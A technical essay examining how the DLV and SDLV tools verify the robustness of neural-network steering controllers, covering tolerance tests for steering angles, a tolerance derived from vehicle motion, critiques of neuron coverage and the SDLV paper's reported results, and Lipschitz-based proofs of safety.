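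In the first hidden layer, the search selects neurons 17 and 19. The new region lets neuron 17 vary by up to 3.6 in either direction from its original value, and neuron 19 by up to 3.52. These widths follow from the covering condition. If neuron 17 stays positive throughout the square, its value is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c. Each coordinate can move by 1, so the value can change by as much as |w₁| + |w₂|, and the new region must extend at least that far in each direction.

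We can map the new grid points back to the input plane to see where they lie. As long as both neurons are positive, their values give two linear equations in the two input coordinates, which normally have exactly one solution. That input then determines the values of the other 18 neurons. The rectangular box in the hidden layer becomes a parallelogram in the input plane, and the weights of the two neurons set the directions of its slanted grid lines. The covering condition requires this parallelogram to contain the whole square.

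The new grid is also finer. With ε = 0.1 and equal spans, a step that moves both neurons can change each by at most about 0.07, in a box more than 7 units wide. Huang and colleagues report that the new region and manipulations satisfy the covering condition and refinement by layer, and that one of the mapped-back points has a different class. DLV therefore reports a counterexample in the first hidden layer and does not need to search the other two. Because the parallelogram extends beyond the square, the mapped-back point is a counterexample for the original region only if it also lies inside the square.

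Moving to a hidden layer may not have been necessary. Steps of 0.1 in the input layer would have given a grid of only 441 points, and a search of those points might have found the same change without a solver.

For images, one comparison suggests that searching hidden layers brought little advantage. In *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Huang compares DLV with DeepGame, a later tool that uses the two-player game to change pixels directly. For handwritten digits, DeepGame's counterexamples changed 6.1 pixels on average and took 4 seconds to find, while DLV's changed 13.0 pixels and took 181 seconds. On small colour photographs the pixel counts were closer, 2.9 against 3.5, but DLV was still about 30 times slower. The tools differ in more than the layer they search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Still, Huang's later guarantees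 apply to a grid in the input layer and do not rely on refinement between layers.

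## Deciding when a steering angle counts as wrong

A steering angle has no class for DLV to compare, so the search needs another test at each grid point. Several tests are possible, and the meaning of a "safe" result depends on the test.

### Four tests

Let x be the original image and y an altered one. The network steers at angles f(x) and f(y), and h is the angle that a human driver chose at x. There are four obvious ways to judge f(y):

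- **Own output:** |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ t
- **Human label:** |f(y) − h| ≤ t
- **Fixed band:** a ≤ f(y) ≤ b
- **One-sided limit:** f(y) ≥ c, or f(y) ≤ c

Suppose the road bends gently to the right and positive angles mean right. The driver chose 6.0 degrees, and the network steers at 4.8 degrees on the original image. The tolerance t is 1 degree, the band for gentle right turns runs from 1 to 5 degrees, and the one-sided limit requires an angle of at least 0. The tests then give these results:

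| Image | Angle | Own output | Human label | Fixed band | One-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8° | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Altered image A | 5.1° | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Altered image B | 3.9° | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Altered image C | 1.2° | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Altered image D | 20° | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The own-output test is the condition for local robustness. It needs no human label, so it works on any image. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and use it when they don't know a program's correct output. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the idea to driving networks, gives the example that sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), whatever the value of sin(x).

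Because f(x) may already be wrong, image B passes even though its angle is 2.1 degrees from the driver's. An angle that passes can differ from the driver's by up to |f(x) − h| + t, which is 2.2 degrees here. To address this, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, check each network's ordinary steering by having it drive a simulated road in clear conditions. They use the own-output test only for the extra deviation that fog, night or low sun causes.

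The human-label test measures the error that matters more directly, but someone has to choose the tolerance. *DeepTest* (2017) ties it to the errors that the network already makes. It accepts an altered image if

(h − f(y))² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The user sets λ, trading false alarms against missed errors. Wu and colleagues used λ = 5 when they ran DeepTest. With that setting, a network with a root mean squared error of 1 degree may deviate from the label by 2.2 degrees, and a network with an error of 3 degrees may deviate by 6.7. The worse network gets the easier test.

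A network can also fail a label-based test on the original image, before any manipulation, as in the first row of the table. The original image then counts as a counterexample, and although the network may be steering badly there, the failure is not evidence about its robustness. DeepTest's rule with λ = 5 limits such failures to fewer than one in five original images. If a fifth or more had squared errors above five times the average, those errors alone would make the average higher than it is. SDLV can have the same problem because it combines two label-based limits with a condition on the share of active neurons.

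Dividing steering angles into fixed bands turns the problem back into classification, so DLV could search for a change of band without any new theory. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses three bands on a simulator's steering scale: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.4. Outputs of 0.099 and 0.101 are practically the same command but fall in different bands, while −0.09 and 0.09 share a band. In the table, image A fails after a change of 0.3 degrees and image C passes after a change of 3.6 degrees. Narrower bands would catch image C but would also add more band edges that small changes could cross.

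One-sided limits are the weakest of the four. Parameshwaran and Wang require an output of at most 0 for images of left turns and at least 0 for images of right turns, which would allow the 20-degree swerve in the last row. When they varied image brightness by up to 20%, one of their two networks met the limit for right turns but failed to stay between 0.1 and 0.4. The result doesn't show how far outside that range the output went.

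A one-sided limit can rule out gross errors, and it may be all that a verifier can prove. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network built by Audi that predicts the next waypoint and the car's orientation there. They proved that its predictions would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends right, provided that its neuron values stay within limits derived from the training data. They could not prove that its predictions would never steer the car straight ahead in the same bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

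For a layer-by-layer search, the own-output test is the best choice. It needs nothing except the network, and the original image always passes.

### Small steps that add up

Replacing "same class" with "within tolerance" everywhere in DLV's theory would make the theory invalid, because it relies on "same class" being transitive: if a has the same class as b, and b has the same class as c, then a has the same class as c. DLV counts changes of class between neighbouring points on a ladder, and transitivity ensures that a count of zero means every point has the class of the starting point a₀.

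Being within tolerance is not transitive. Let the tolerance be 1 degree, and count a change only when two neighbouring angles differ by more than that. Suppose the angles along a ladder are

0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0.

Each step changes the angle by 0.4 degrees, which is within the 1-degree tolerance, so no step counts as a change. The search would therefore report a 0-variation even though the last angle differs from the first by 2 degrees. A finer grid would make this worse, because smaller steps are even less likely to exceed the tolerance.

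Adding up the sizes of the changes instead would catch the drift, since five steps of 0.4 degrees make 2 degrees. But the changes between the angles 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 also add up to 2 degrees, even though the angle never moves more than 0.4 degrees from the start. This test is safe to rely on but would reject many harmless networks, especially on long ladders.

The remedy is to compare every point with the starting point. The condition for a continuous output is then

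|f(a) − f(a₀)| ≤ t for every point a on every ladder,

where f(a) is the angle that the rest of the network computes from activation a. On the drifting ladder, the search now stops at the third step, where the angle reaches 1.2 degrees. This costs almost nothing, because the search needs the angle at every grid point anyway. It is also closer to what Huang and colleagues mean by general safety, which compares every activation in the region with the original.

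With a fixed reference, each point is either safe or unsafe, and these two verdicts behave like classes. DLV's method works again if it counts changes of verdict, and its theorems still hold with "verdict" in place of "class". A point is now safe if its angle lies in the band from f(x) − t to f(x) + t. The edges of this band are always the tolerance t away from the original angle, whereas a fixed band can have an edge right next to it.

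The same repair works with a human label as the reference, as long as the program first checks whether the original image passes. If the original image and every other point fail, the verdict never changes, so a program that only counted changes would find none and report the network as safe.

### A tolerance from the car's motion

None of this tells us how large t should be. Ghalan and colleagues derive a value from how far a steering error carries a car sideways. Their simulated lane is 3.500 metres wide and their car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A car in the centre of the lane therefore has

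(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

to spare on each side.

They treat the car as a bicycle with its wheels a distance L apart, moving at constant speed v. Suppose the front wheel has a small constant error d, in radians. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The error turns the car at a rate of (v/L) · tan d, which is close to v·d/L for small angles. After t seconds, the car points v·d·t/L radians away from the lane's direction.
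2. Because it points away from the lane's direction, the car moves sideways at about v times that angle, or v²·d·t/L.
3. Adding up this sideways motion over T seconds gives the lateral offset

y = v²T²d / (2L).

Setting y to the available space and solving for d gives the largest error that the car can absorb:

d = 2Ly / (v²T²).

With y = 0.668 m, L = 3.005 m, v = 8.94 m/s (20 miles per hour) and T = 1.85 s, d is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees. The simulator's steering scale ends at 70 degrees, so d is 0.0120 of the full range.

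NVIDIA's network outputs 1/r instead of an angle, and for a bicycle 1/r is approximately d/L. The tolerance on 1/r is therefore 2y/(v²T²), or about 0.0049 per metre, and no longer depends on the wheelbase. On a straight road, a network that steered for a curve of radius 205 metres would just use up the available space.

The tolerance shrinks with the square of speed. If T stays the same, it falls to 0.21 degrees at 40 miles per hour and 0.09 degrees at 60, so a single tolerance for all speeds is hard to justify. Wu and colleagues set theirs at 6 degrees because they judged that a larger change would probably cause an accident. Their steering range of 25 degrees to either side suggests that they mean the angle of the front wheels. If so, a constant error of 6 degrees would take Ghalan's car out of its lane in about 0.7 seconds at 20 miles per hour.

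The value of T matters as much as the speed, and it is much harder to know. T is how long an error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering bias at which simulated laps of a highway began to fail, rather than deriving it from physics, and then reused it on a second road. They report that all their highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T, which includes the 1.5 seconds that a surprised human driver typically needs to react. Since T is squared, this corresponds to an almost threefold range of tolerances. The verdicts therefore don't depend on the exact figure of 0.84, but anyone who uses that figure for another car or network is also using the fitted T.

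The derivation also assumes that the car starts in the centre of the lane and parallel to it. If the car is already 0.3 metres off-centre, the tolerance for error towards the nearer edge is only 0.46 degrees. The bicycle model leaves out tyre slip and steering delay, so the figures for higher speeds are rough.

### One image or a stretch of road

A tolerance of 0.84 degrees applies to an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the simulated car receives a new steering command every 0.2 seconds. If one command is wrong by 10 degrees, the car moves only about 9 centimetres sideways before the next command. It then points 6 degrees off course, but later commands can correct that.

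Ghalan and colleagues first applied the limit to the worst single image. This rejected networks that drove without trouble, and it ranked two of their test cases in the wrong order. They found that no other threshold would fix the problem. They now average the deviations at P places along the road and require

|(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_P) / P| ≤ t,

where Δₚ is the difference between the angles on the altered and the clear image at place p. A brief error to the left and another to the right cancel out, while a persistent bias does not.

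DLV searches around one image at a time, so it cannot check this average directly. It could still prove that the average is small enough by showing that every deviation is at most 0.84 degrees. A counterexample above 0.84 degrees shows that the network exceeded the tolerance on that image, but not that the average exceeds it or that the car would leave its lane.

Averaging over a whole road can also hide a dangerous error. On the second road, Ghalan and colleagues check 133 places spaced 1.6 seconds of driving apart. Suppose the angle is wrong by 5 degrees at two consecutive places and in between, and correct everywhere else. By their formula, the car leaves its lane in about 0.8 seconds. Yet the average deviation is 10/133, or about 0.08 degrees, less than a tenth of the tolerance. An average over a moving window of about T seconds would fit the derivation better.

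### Steering and braking together

Some networks output several numbers at once. The simplest extension gives each output its own tolerance:

|fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ tᵢ for every output i.

For a network that steers and brakes, a verifier can check separately whether the car can steer too far left, steer too far right, brake too hard or brake too little. The network is safe if none of these can happen. Using separate tolerances for steering and braking also avoids having to decide how many degrees of steering are equivalent to a given amount of braking, which a single distance between output vectors would require.

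But separate tolerances for steering and braking can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the altered image makes the network brake less, so the car travels at 12 m/s instead of 8.94. The formula then allows a steering error of about 0.47 degrees instead of 0.84. An error of 0.6 degrees would still pass a steering test with a limit of 0.84, and the weaker braking might pass its own test, but together they would take the car out of its lane.

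Cheng and colleagues use a more flexible rule, which counts an output as unsafe if it satisfies several linear inequalities at once, such as "steering more than 0.5 degrees too far right, and braking below 20%". The network is safe if no permitted input produces such an output. This kind of rule can forbid a combination of outputs that are each harmless alone. The true limit depends on v²d, which isn't linear, so an engineer would have to approximate it with several such rules.

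### An aircraft on a runway

TaxiNet, a network that helps a small aircraft taxi along a runway, shows how the test changes when a known formula turns a network's outputs into a command. From a camera on the right wing, it estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. As *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes, a simple controller then computes the steering angle

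φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. Because this formula and the network's last layer are both linear, *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) merges them, so that the network outputs the command directly.

If an altered image shifts the two estimates by Δp and Δθ, the command stays within tolerance when

|0.74Δp + 0.44Δθ| ≤ t.

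Separate tolerances for p and θ would be misleading here because their errors can cancel or add up. An error of −1.7 degrees in θ almost cancels an error of 1 metre in p, but an error of +1.7 degrees adds to it, and together they change the steering command by about 1.5 degrees.

A requirement on the aircraft's position gives a value for t. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required TaxiNet to keep within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Suppose both errors are constant. The aircraft settles on a straight path where θ = 0 and the command is zero, which means

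0.74(p + Δp) + 0.44Δθ = 0.

Its distance from the centreline is then |0.74Δp + 0.44Δθ| / 0.74. To keep this below 1.5 metres, t must be at most 0.74 × 1.5 = 1.11 degrees. *SAVER* (2024) uses a stricter limit of 1 metre, which would reduce the maximum t to 0.74 degrees.

This tolerance does not include the speed or T. The car's formula assumes that nothing corrects the error while it lasts. TaxiNet keeps estimating the aircraft's position, so a constant error only shifts the line that the aircraft follows. A steering network also receives new images of the lane as the car drifts, but no explicit formula describes how strongly it steers back, so the fitted T has to compensate for the missing formula. The aircraft's tolerance is also incomplete, because it limits where the aircraft settles but not how far it swings on the way there.

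*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* aims to verify that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre, which avoids setting a tolerance on the steering command. These properties are closer to what an engineer wants, but checking them requires a model of the aircraft's motion and of the images its camera would record.

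## SDLV, the version of the search built for steering

Wu and colleagues took SDLV's method from DLV, except for the test of whether an altered image has the same class as the original. To pass, the altered image must meet three conditions, two on the steering angle and one on the number of active neurons.

### The test for "same class"

Let h be the human driver's angle for the original image x, and let f(y) be the network's angle for an altered image y. SDLV rescales angles so that 25 degrees becomes 1. The two images have the same class if

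- NC(y) = NC(x),
- |h − f(y)| ≤ μ · RMSE, and
- |h − f(y)| ≤ 0.04 · ξ.

NC is **neuron coverage**, the share of the network's neurons that an image activates. RMSE is the network's root mean squared error on a set of original images. The user sets μ and ξ. If y fails any of the three conditions, SDLV reports it as a counterexample.

Wu and colleagues call the two angle limits slack relationships because they allow harmless variation. The limit μ · RMSE depends on the network's usual error and is equivalent to DeepTest's rule, with μ² in place of λ. The other limit, ξ, is a fixed tolerance that can be converted to degrees, since 0.04 on the rescaled axis is one degree.

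Both limits apply to the same quantity, so only the smaller one has any effect, and together they are equivalent to a human-label test with a single tolerance. With an RMSE of 3 degrees, μ² = 5 and ξ = 5, the limits are 6.7 and 5 degrees, and any image that meets the 5-degree limit also meets the other.

Neuron coverage is the fraction of the network's neurons that an image activates. In a fully connected layer, a neuron counts as active if its value exceeds 0.2. In a convolutional layer, each kernel produces a grid of values called a feature map. SDLV counts each map as one neuron, which is active if the map's average exceeds 0.2. Two images have equal coverage if they activate the same number of neurons, even if the neurons are different.

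SDLV takes this measure from DeepTest, which uses coverage to choose test images by favouring combinations of image transformations that activate new neurons. SDLV instead uses coverage to decide whether an image is a counterexample.

### Algorithm 2

Algorithm 2 in the SDLV paper adds two steps to DLV's procedure. First, the user sets μ and ξ. Then, in each layer, after choosing the region and the manipulations, SDLV uses the three conditions to decide which altered images have the same class as the original. The search and the move to the next layer are the same as in DLV.

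SDLV compares each altered image with the original rather than with the previous point on the ladder, so it detects when small steps add up to more than the tolerance.

But DLV's theory assumes that the class depends only on the activation in the layer it is searching, and the coverage condition violates this assumption from the second hidden layer onwards. The later layers compute the steering angle from that activation alone, but neuron coverage also counts neurons in earlier layers. Two images can produce the same activation in the third layer, and so the same angle, but activate different numbers of neurons in the first. SDLV could then accept one image and report the other as a counterexample. This doesn't affect the main experiments, which search only the first hidden layer.

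### The network and its training data

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of NVIDIA's nine-layer design for more than six hours. It takes colour images of 135×240 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. It has over a million parameters, while Bojarski and colleagues report 250,000 for the original. The larger images probably explain the difference, because they give the first fully connected layer more inputs and therefore more weights.

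The training images come from Sully Chen, who built a steering network in high school. In Towards Data Science's *How a High School Junior Made a Self-Driving Car*, he recalls taping a webcam to his windscreen and reading the steering wheel's angle from the car's internal data network. He also added an inverse tangent function to the output of NVIDIA's design, which he says made no practical difference. The network that Wu and colleagues tested also has this function.

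Chen's download page, *driving datasets*, offers collections of about 45,500 and 63,000 images taken around Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro in California. The page includes a warning never to let software trained on these images drive a car. The SDLV experiments therefore test NVIDIA's design, but not the trained network that NVIDIA used to drive on public roads.

### How large is the first layer?

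Wu and colleagues state that the first hidden layer has 1,824 dimensions, which should mean 1,824 neuron values. This is exactly the number of parameters in NVIDIA's first convolutional layer. That layer has 24 kernels, each with 5×5 weights for each of three colours, plus one constant per kernel:

24 × (5 × 5 × 3) + 24 = 1,824.

The layer should have far more neuron values than that. A 5×5 kernel that moves two pixels at a time, without padding at the edges of the image, fits into 66 positions vertically and 118 horizontally. With 24 kernels, this gives

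66 × 118 × 24 = 186,912 values.

The paper's percentages could be based on either 1,824 or 186,912 dimensions. The paper says that one counterexample changed 27 dimensions, or 0.0148% of 1,824, and that another changed 111, or 0.06%. The correct shares of 1,824 are 1.48% and 6.1%. The simplest explanation is that someone added a percent sign to a fraction, but the printed figures are also close to the shares of 186,912, which are 0.0144% and 0.059%.

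So it is unclear how much of the layer SDLV searched. Varying 150 values would cover 8.2% of a layer with 1,824 values, but 0.08% of one with 186,912.

### How many counterexamples SDLV found

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues chose 100 test images at random and set μ² and ξ to 5. They used single-path search and allowed manipulations to change the selected values in steps of 1. They ran DeepTest's guided search for comparison, with λ = 5:

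| Method | Success rate | Average L1 distance | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | 19% | 25,731 | 159.6 |
| SDLV, up to 50 dimensions | 37% | 10,246 | 97.08 |
| SDLV, up to 150 dimensions | 52% | 16,531 | 112.55 |
| SDLV, up to 300 dimensions | 73% | 38,360 | 199.66 |

SDLV took between 5 and 25 minutes to find a counterexample and used about 6.4 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer. The paper also shows an image for which a search of 300 dimensions in the first hidden layer found none. It reports no image for which SDLV completed the search in every layer without finding a counterexample, although Wu and colleagues give this as the condition for verifying the network.

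SDLV finds more counterexamples than DeepTest partly because its test is stricter. When Wu and colleagues used only the limit equivalent to DeepTest's, SDLV still found counterexamples for 43% of the images at 150 dimensions, more than twice DeepTest's rate. But DeepTest can only make changes that imitate real conditions, such as fog or a tilted camera. SDLV can change neuron values in any combination, so the image it reconstructs from them may not look like anything a camera would record.

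The distances suggest that many of these images looked very different from the originals. Each image has 97,200 values, so the smallest average L1 distance in the table is an average change of 0.105 per value. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the range from black to white would produce about the same distance. At 300 dimensions, the average change is 0.39 per value, which is more than the average difference of 0.33 between two images of random noise with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

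The distances at 300 dimensions are also impossible if every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. In that case no value can change by more than 1, so squaring a change never makes it larger. The squared L2 distance of an image therefore cannot exceed its L1 distance, and the same holds for the averages. But the average L2 distance is 199.66, and its square, 39,864, is more than the average L1 distance of 38,360. Unless the distances use some other scale, at least some of the altered images contain pixel values outside the valid range.

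These averages include unsuccessful searches, for which SDLV returns the last image it tried, so the actual counterexamples may be closer to the originals. Wu and colleagues count the large distances at 300 dimensions as an advantage over DeepTest, because counterexamples that are further away may be more likely to cause errors in other networks. That would be useful for an attack, but large distances are a drawback for verification, since the region should contain only images that a person would take for the same scene.

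### The expert filter

Wu and colleagues had three domain experts inspect the images that SDLV returned, and counted an image as a counterexample only if all three agreed.

The experts' review makes the reported counterexamples more credible, but the paper doesn't describe how they judged an image or how many they rejected. The success rates therefore reflect both the tool and the experts, and SDLV's own rate of false alarms is unknown. *DeepTest* does report the result of its manual check, which found 130 false alarms among the 6,339 errors reported with λ = 5, or about 2%.

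The filter also makes the remaining images harder to interpret. At 150 dimensions, 48 of the 100 images had no confirmed counterexample. SDLV may have found nothing for some of these, and the experts may have rejected the image it returned for others. The share of images that SDLV itself reported as safe could therefore be well below 48%.

### The case for neuron coverage

To justify the coverage condition, Wu and colleagues ran the network on 3,000 test images and compared each image's neuron coverage with its predicted angle. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.25. Coverage also differed between left and right turns. They conclude that coverage changes with the angle, so it can be used as a reference for whether two angles are the same.

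A correlation of −0.25 is too weak for this purpose. Its square is about 0.06, so differences in coverage account for about 6% of the variation in the ranking of angles. The correlation is statistically significant, but with 3,000 images even a weak one will be. It also varies between networks. In *DeepTest*, it ranges from −0.19 to 0.78 across three networks and their parts.

Even a strong correlation across different roads would not show that two versions of one image with equal coverage lead to similar angles. The toy network with the 5-degree spike is a counterexample. None of its three neurons exceeds 0.06 in the region, so with a threshold of 0.2 its coverage is zero throughout, and the coverage condition misses the entire spike.

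Coverage can also change when the angle barely does. If a neuron's value rises from 0.199 to 0.201, coverage increases, even if the steering hardly changes. Conditions that should not affect steering often change coverage a lot. When the DeepTest team changed the brightness of road images, the median increase in coverage was 67% for the convolutional part of one network and 269% for another. SDLV's condition would fail any image whose coverage changed, even if the car steered exactly as before.

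Other researchers have questioned coverage as a measure of a network's quality. Dong, Liu and colleagues found in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reviews this work and cites an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which considering coverage led to fewer test inputs being found. These studies concern coverage as a goal for testing, so they bear only indirectly on SDLV's use of it to compare two images.

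Wu and colleagues also make a practical argument. If the angle limits are too loose, they occasionally miss real counterexamples, and coverage can catch some of them. To test this, they repeated the search on the same 100 images with only some of the conditions, using 150 dimensions and the same settings:

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage only | 29% |
| Limit based on RMSE only | 43% |
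| Fixed limit only | 47% |
| Both angle limits | 51% |
| Both angle limits and neuron coverage | 52% |

The best evidence for coverage is the 29% result when it was used alone. If the experts filtered these results too, SDLV used changes in coverage to find 29 images that all three experts accepted as counterexamples. But adding coverage to the angle limits gained only one image in 100, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that coverage "plays a certain role".

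The table gives a reason to distrust such a small difference. One angle limit always makes the other redundant, so using both should give the same result as using the stricter one alone. Wu and colleagues identify the fixed limit as the stricter one, but it gave 47% alone and 51% when combined with the other. If the program follows the printed formulas, something other than the conditions changed the result by four images, perhaps randomness in the search or inconsistency in the experts' judgements. Either could easily account for the one extra image that Wu and colleagues credit to coverage.

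Because experts filter the results, adding the coverage condition could lower the success rate as well as raise it. SDLV stops at the first image that fails any condition, so with coverage included it might stop at a harmless image that the experts then reject, when it would otherwise have gone on to find a dangerous one.

An image must meet all three conditions to pass, so adding the coverage condition can only make SDLV reject more images. A "safe" result still means that the steering angle stayed within both limits, because those limits are the other two conditions. But an "unsafe" result may mean only that the number of active neurons changed, even though the steering angle stayed well within tolerance.

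### The choice of μ and ξ

Wu and colleagues tested three other settings on a new random sample of 100 images, again with 150 dimensions:

| μ² | ξ | Success rate | Average L1 distance | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 63% | 12,162 | 97.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 57% | 14,964 | 104.07 |
| 6 | 6 | 42% | 17,610 | 116 |

Stricter limits lead to more counterexamples, with smaller changes to the image. Wu and colleagues warn that stricter limits also produce more false alarms. They attribute part of the 42% in the last row to neuron coverage making up for loose limits, but they did not test this by repeating the search without coverage.

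To justify their usual setting of 5, they write that *DeepTest*'s experiments reported the same values as optimal. But *DeepTest* has no parameter ξ and does not call any value optimal. It uses λ = 5 with a different parameter, ε = 0.03, which excludes transformations that change the network's average error too much. The number of errors it reports depends strongly on λ. With ε = 0.03, simple transformations gave 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

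At λ = 5, the limit can also be very loose. DeepTest lists a mean squared error of 0.06 for one of its networks, on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees. The limit is then √(5 × 0.06), or about 0.55, which is 13.7 degrees. Wu and colleagues don't give the RMSE of their own network, so its limit is unknown. If the fixed limit of 5 degrees was the stricter one, the RMSE must have been above 5/√5, or about 2.2 degrees.

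They add that neuron coverage can correct the results even if the values are unreasonable, but this can be true only when the angle limits are too loose. Coverage may then happen to catch an image that the limits miss. It cannot correct for limits that are too tight, because it never makes SDLV accept an image that an angle limit has rejected.

They also apply their 6-degree tolerance inconsistently. They choose ξ > 6 so that the angle does not change by more than 6 degrees, but ξ is the permitted deviation in degrees, so a value above 6 allows larger changes. The values of 4, 5 and 6 in their tables do respect the tolerance.

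It is unclear whether these degrees measure the angle of the front wheels or of the steering wheel. The 25-degree scale comes from the car in DeepTest's dataset, where the steering angle is that of the front wheels. Chen recorded the angle of the steering wheel, which in a typical car turns about 15 times as far. *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning Based self-driving Car Using Transfer Learning* (2020) describes a collection of 45,400 images from the same two places, apparently one of Chen's, with angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Wu and colleagues mention no conversion. If they used Chen's labels directly, their 6-degree tolerance is about 0.4 degrees at the front wheels.

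### From 2.57 to 0.23 degrees

In the SDLV paper's main example of multi-path search, SDLV took about 27 minutes to find an altered image that changed the predicted angle from 2.57 to 0.23 degrees. Wu and colleagues present it as a counterexample and point out how little the image changed. Its L1 distance from the original is 420 and its L2 distance is 11.225, as would result from changing 1,400 of the 97,200 values by 0.3 each. These distances are much smaller than the averages for single-path search.

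The angle changed by 2.34 degrees, less than half the 5 degrees that the fixed limit allows when ξ = 5. Wu and colleagues assume that the network's original output is correct, which would make h equal to 2.57. Under that assumption, the altered image meets the fixed limit. It could fail the limit based on RMSE only if the RMSE were below about 1.05 degrees, but then the fixed limit would not be the stricter of the two, and they report that it was. Given what they report, the most likely reason for the "unsafe" result is a change in neuron coverage.

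The driver's angle may instead have differed from the network's. If the driver chose 5.3 degrees, the network's angle for the altered image would be off by 5.07 degrees, which exceeds the fixed limit. But its angle for the original image would already have been off by 2.73 degrees, so the alteration would account for less than half of the error.

Whether the 2.34-degree change would endanger anyone depends on whether the angle is that of the front wheels or the steering wheel. At the front wheels, the change is well above the 0.84 degrees that Ghalan and colleagues allow for a lasting error at 20 miles per hour. If it is at the steering wheel, the front wheels turn by only about 0.16 degrees, well within that limit.

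## When finding no counterexample proves that none exists

When DLV or SDLV reports "safe", a finite search has ended without finding a counterexample, but one may still exist. It may lie between two grid points, require changes to two groups of neurons at once, or produce activations outside the box that the search covered. The solver may also have skipped the grid points closest to the counterexample. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in a car rounds its numbers.

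A continuous output such as an angle helps here because, unlike a label, it shows by how much a grid point passed. With a Lipschitz constant, we can convert most of these gaps into degrees and subtract them from the tolerance t. Below, an image's deviation is the difference between the network's angles for that image and for the original.

### The gaps between grid points

Theorem 2 in the DLV paper covers the gaps between the points searched by assuming that the manipulations are minimal, which nobody knows how to check for a large network. With a Lipschitz constant K, we can instead calculate a bound on how much the output changes across each gap.

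Suppose that every point of the region lies within a distance r of some grid point, and let D be the largest deviation at any grid point. Take any point y in the region, and let g be a grid point within r of it. Then

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − f(g)| + |f(g) − f(x)| ≤ K·r + D.

The first step holds because a detour through f(g) is never shorter than the direct route from f(y) to f(x). The second uses the Lipschitz constant for one term and the result of the search for the other. The whole region is therefore safe if

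D ≤ t − K·r.

In other words, the grid points have to meet a stricter tolerance than the region does.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.84 degrees, the value Ghalan and colleagues derived for a car at 20 miles per hour. Suppose also that the brightness and contrast of a road image can each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that K is 15 degrees per unit of L-infinity distance. A grid with a spacing of 0.02 has 11 values each for brightness and contrast, or 121 points. Every combination of brightness and contrast in this range is within 0.01 of a grid point, so r = 0.01 and K·r = 0.15 degrees. The limit at the grid points is then 0.84 − 0.15 = 0.69 degrees.

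| Largest deviation on the grid | Largest possible in the region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60° | 0.75° | proof of safety |
| 0.75° | 0.90° | undecided |
| 0.90° | 1.05° | counterexample |

In the undecided case, every grid point is within tolerance, but a point between them might not be. Halving the spacing halves r and raises the limit to 0.765 degrees. If the largest deviation on the finer grid is still 0.75, the region is safe. If the deviation at a new grid point exceeds 0.84, that point is a counterexample. Otherwise the search can halve the spacing again.

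The search must end unless the largest deviation in the region, M, exactly equals the tolerance, t. Once K·r is smaller than the difference between M and t, the search either proves safety or finds a counterexample. If M is 0.80 degrees, a spacing of 0.005 is small enough. The procedure is sound and complete except when M equals t.

The proof fails if K and r use different distance measures. In L2 distance, the centre of a cell is about 0.014 from the nearest grid point, so an L2 constant of 15 would lower the limit to 0.63 degrees. K must also be a proven upper bound on the slope throughout the region. The steepest slope found at a sample of points is not enough, because the slope may be steeper between them.

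Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report Lipschitz constants, but we can calculate what their settings would require. With steps of 1, every point in a box of selected neurons is within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from a grid point. SDLV's usual limit is 5 degrees, so even if every grid point gave exactly the human driver's angle, a proof would need a Lipschitz constant K of at most 10 degrees per unit. K bounds the combined effect of all the selected neurons changing together, so with 150 of them, the average effect could be at most about 0.07 degrees per neuron, or about 0.01 at a tolerance of 0.84 degrees.

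SDLV's third condition, equal neuron coverage, has no Lipschitz constant because coverage jumps whenever a neuron crosses the threshold of 0.2. Equal coverage at every grid point therefore does not guarantee equal coverage between them. This does not affect a proof about steering, which depends only on the angle limits.

### Pixels have a natural grid, but neurons don't

A search of the input layer sometimes doesn't need K. A grid with steps of one pixel unit, or 1/255 of the range, contains every image that an 8-bit camera can produce. No such image lies between the grid points, so D ≤ t is enough.

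Testing every allowed image is infeasible if each pixel can change separately, but it can take very little computation if all the pixels change together. For example, brightening or darkening a whole image by at most 0.1 of the 0–255 pixel range shifts each pixel by at most 25.5 units. There are only 51 whole-unit shifts, from −25 to 25, so running the network on those 51 images settles whether it is safe under them, however steeply its output changes with brightness.

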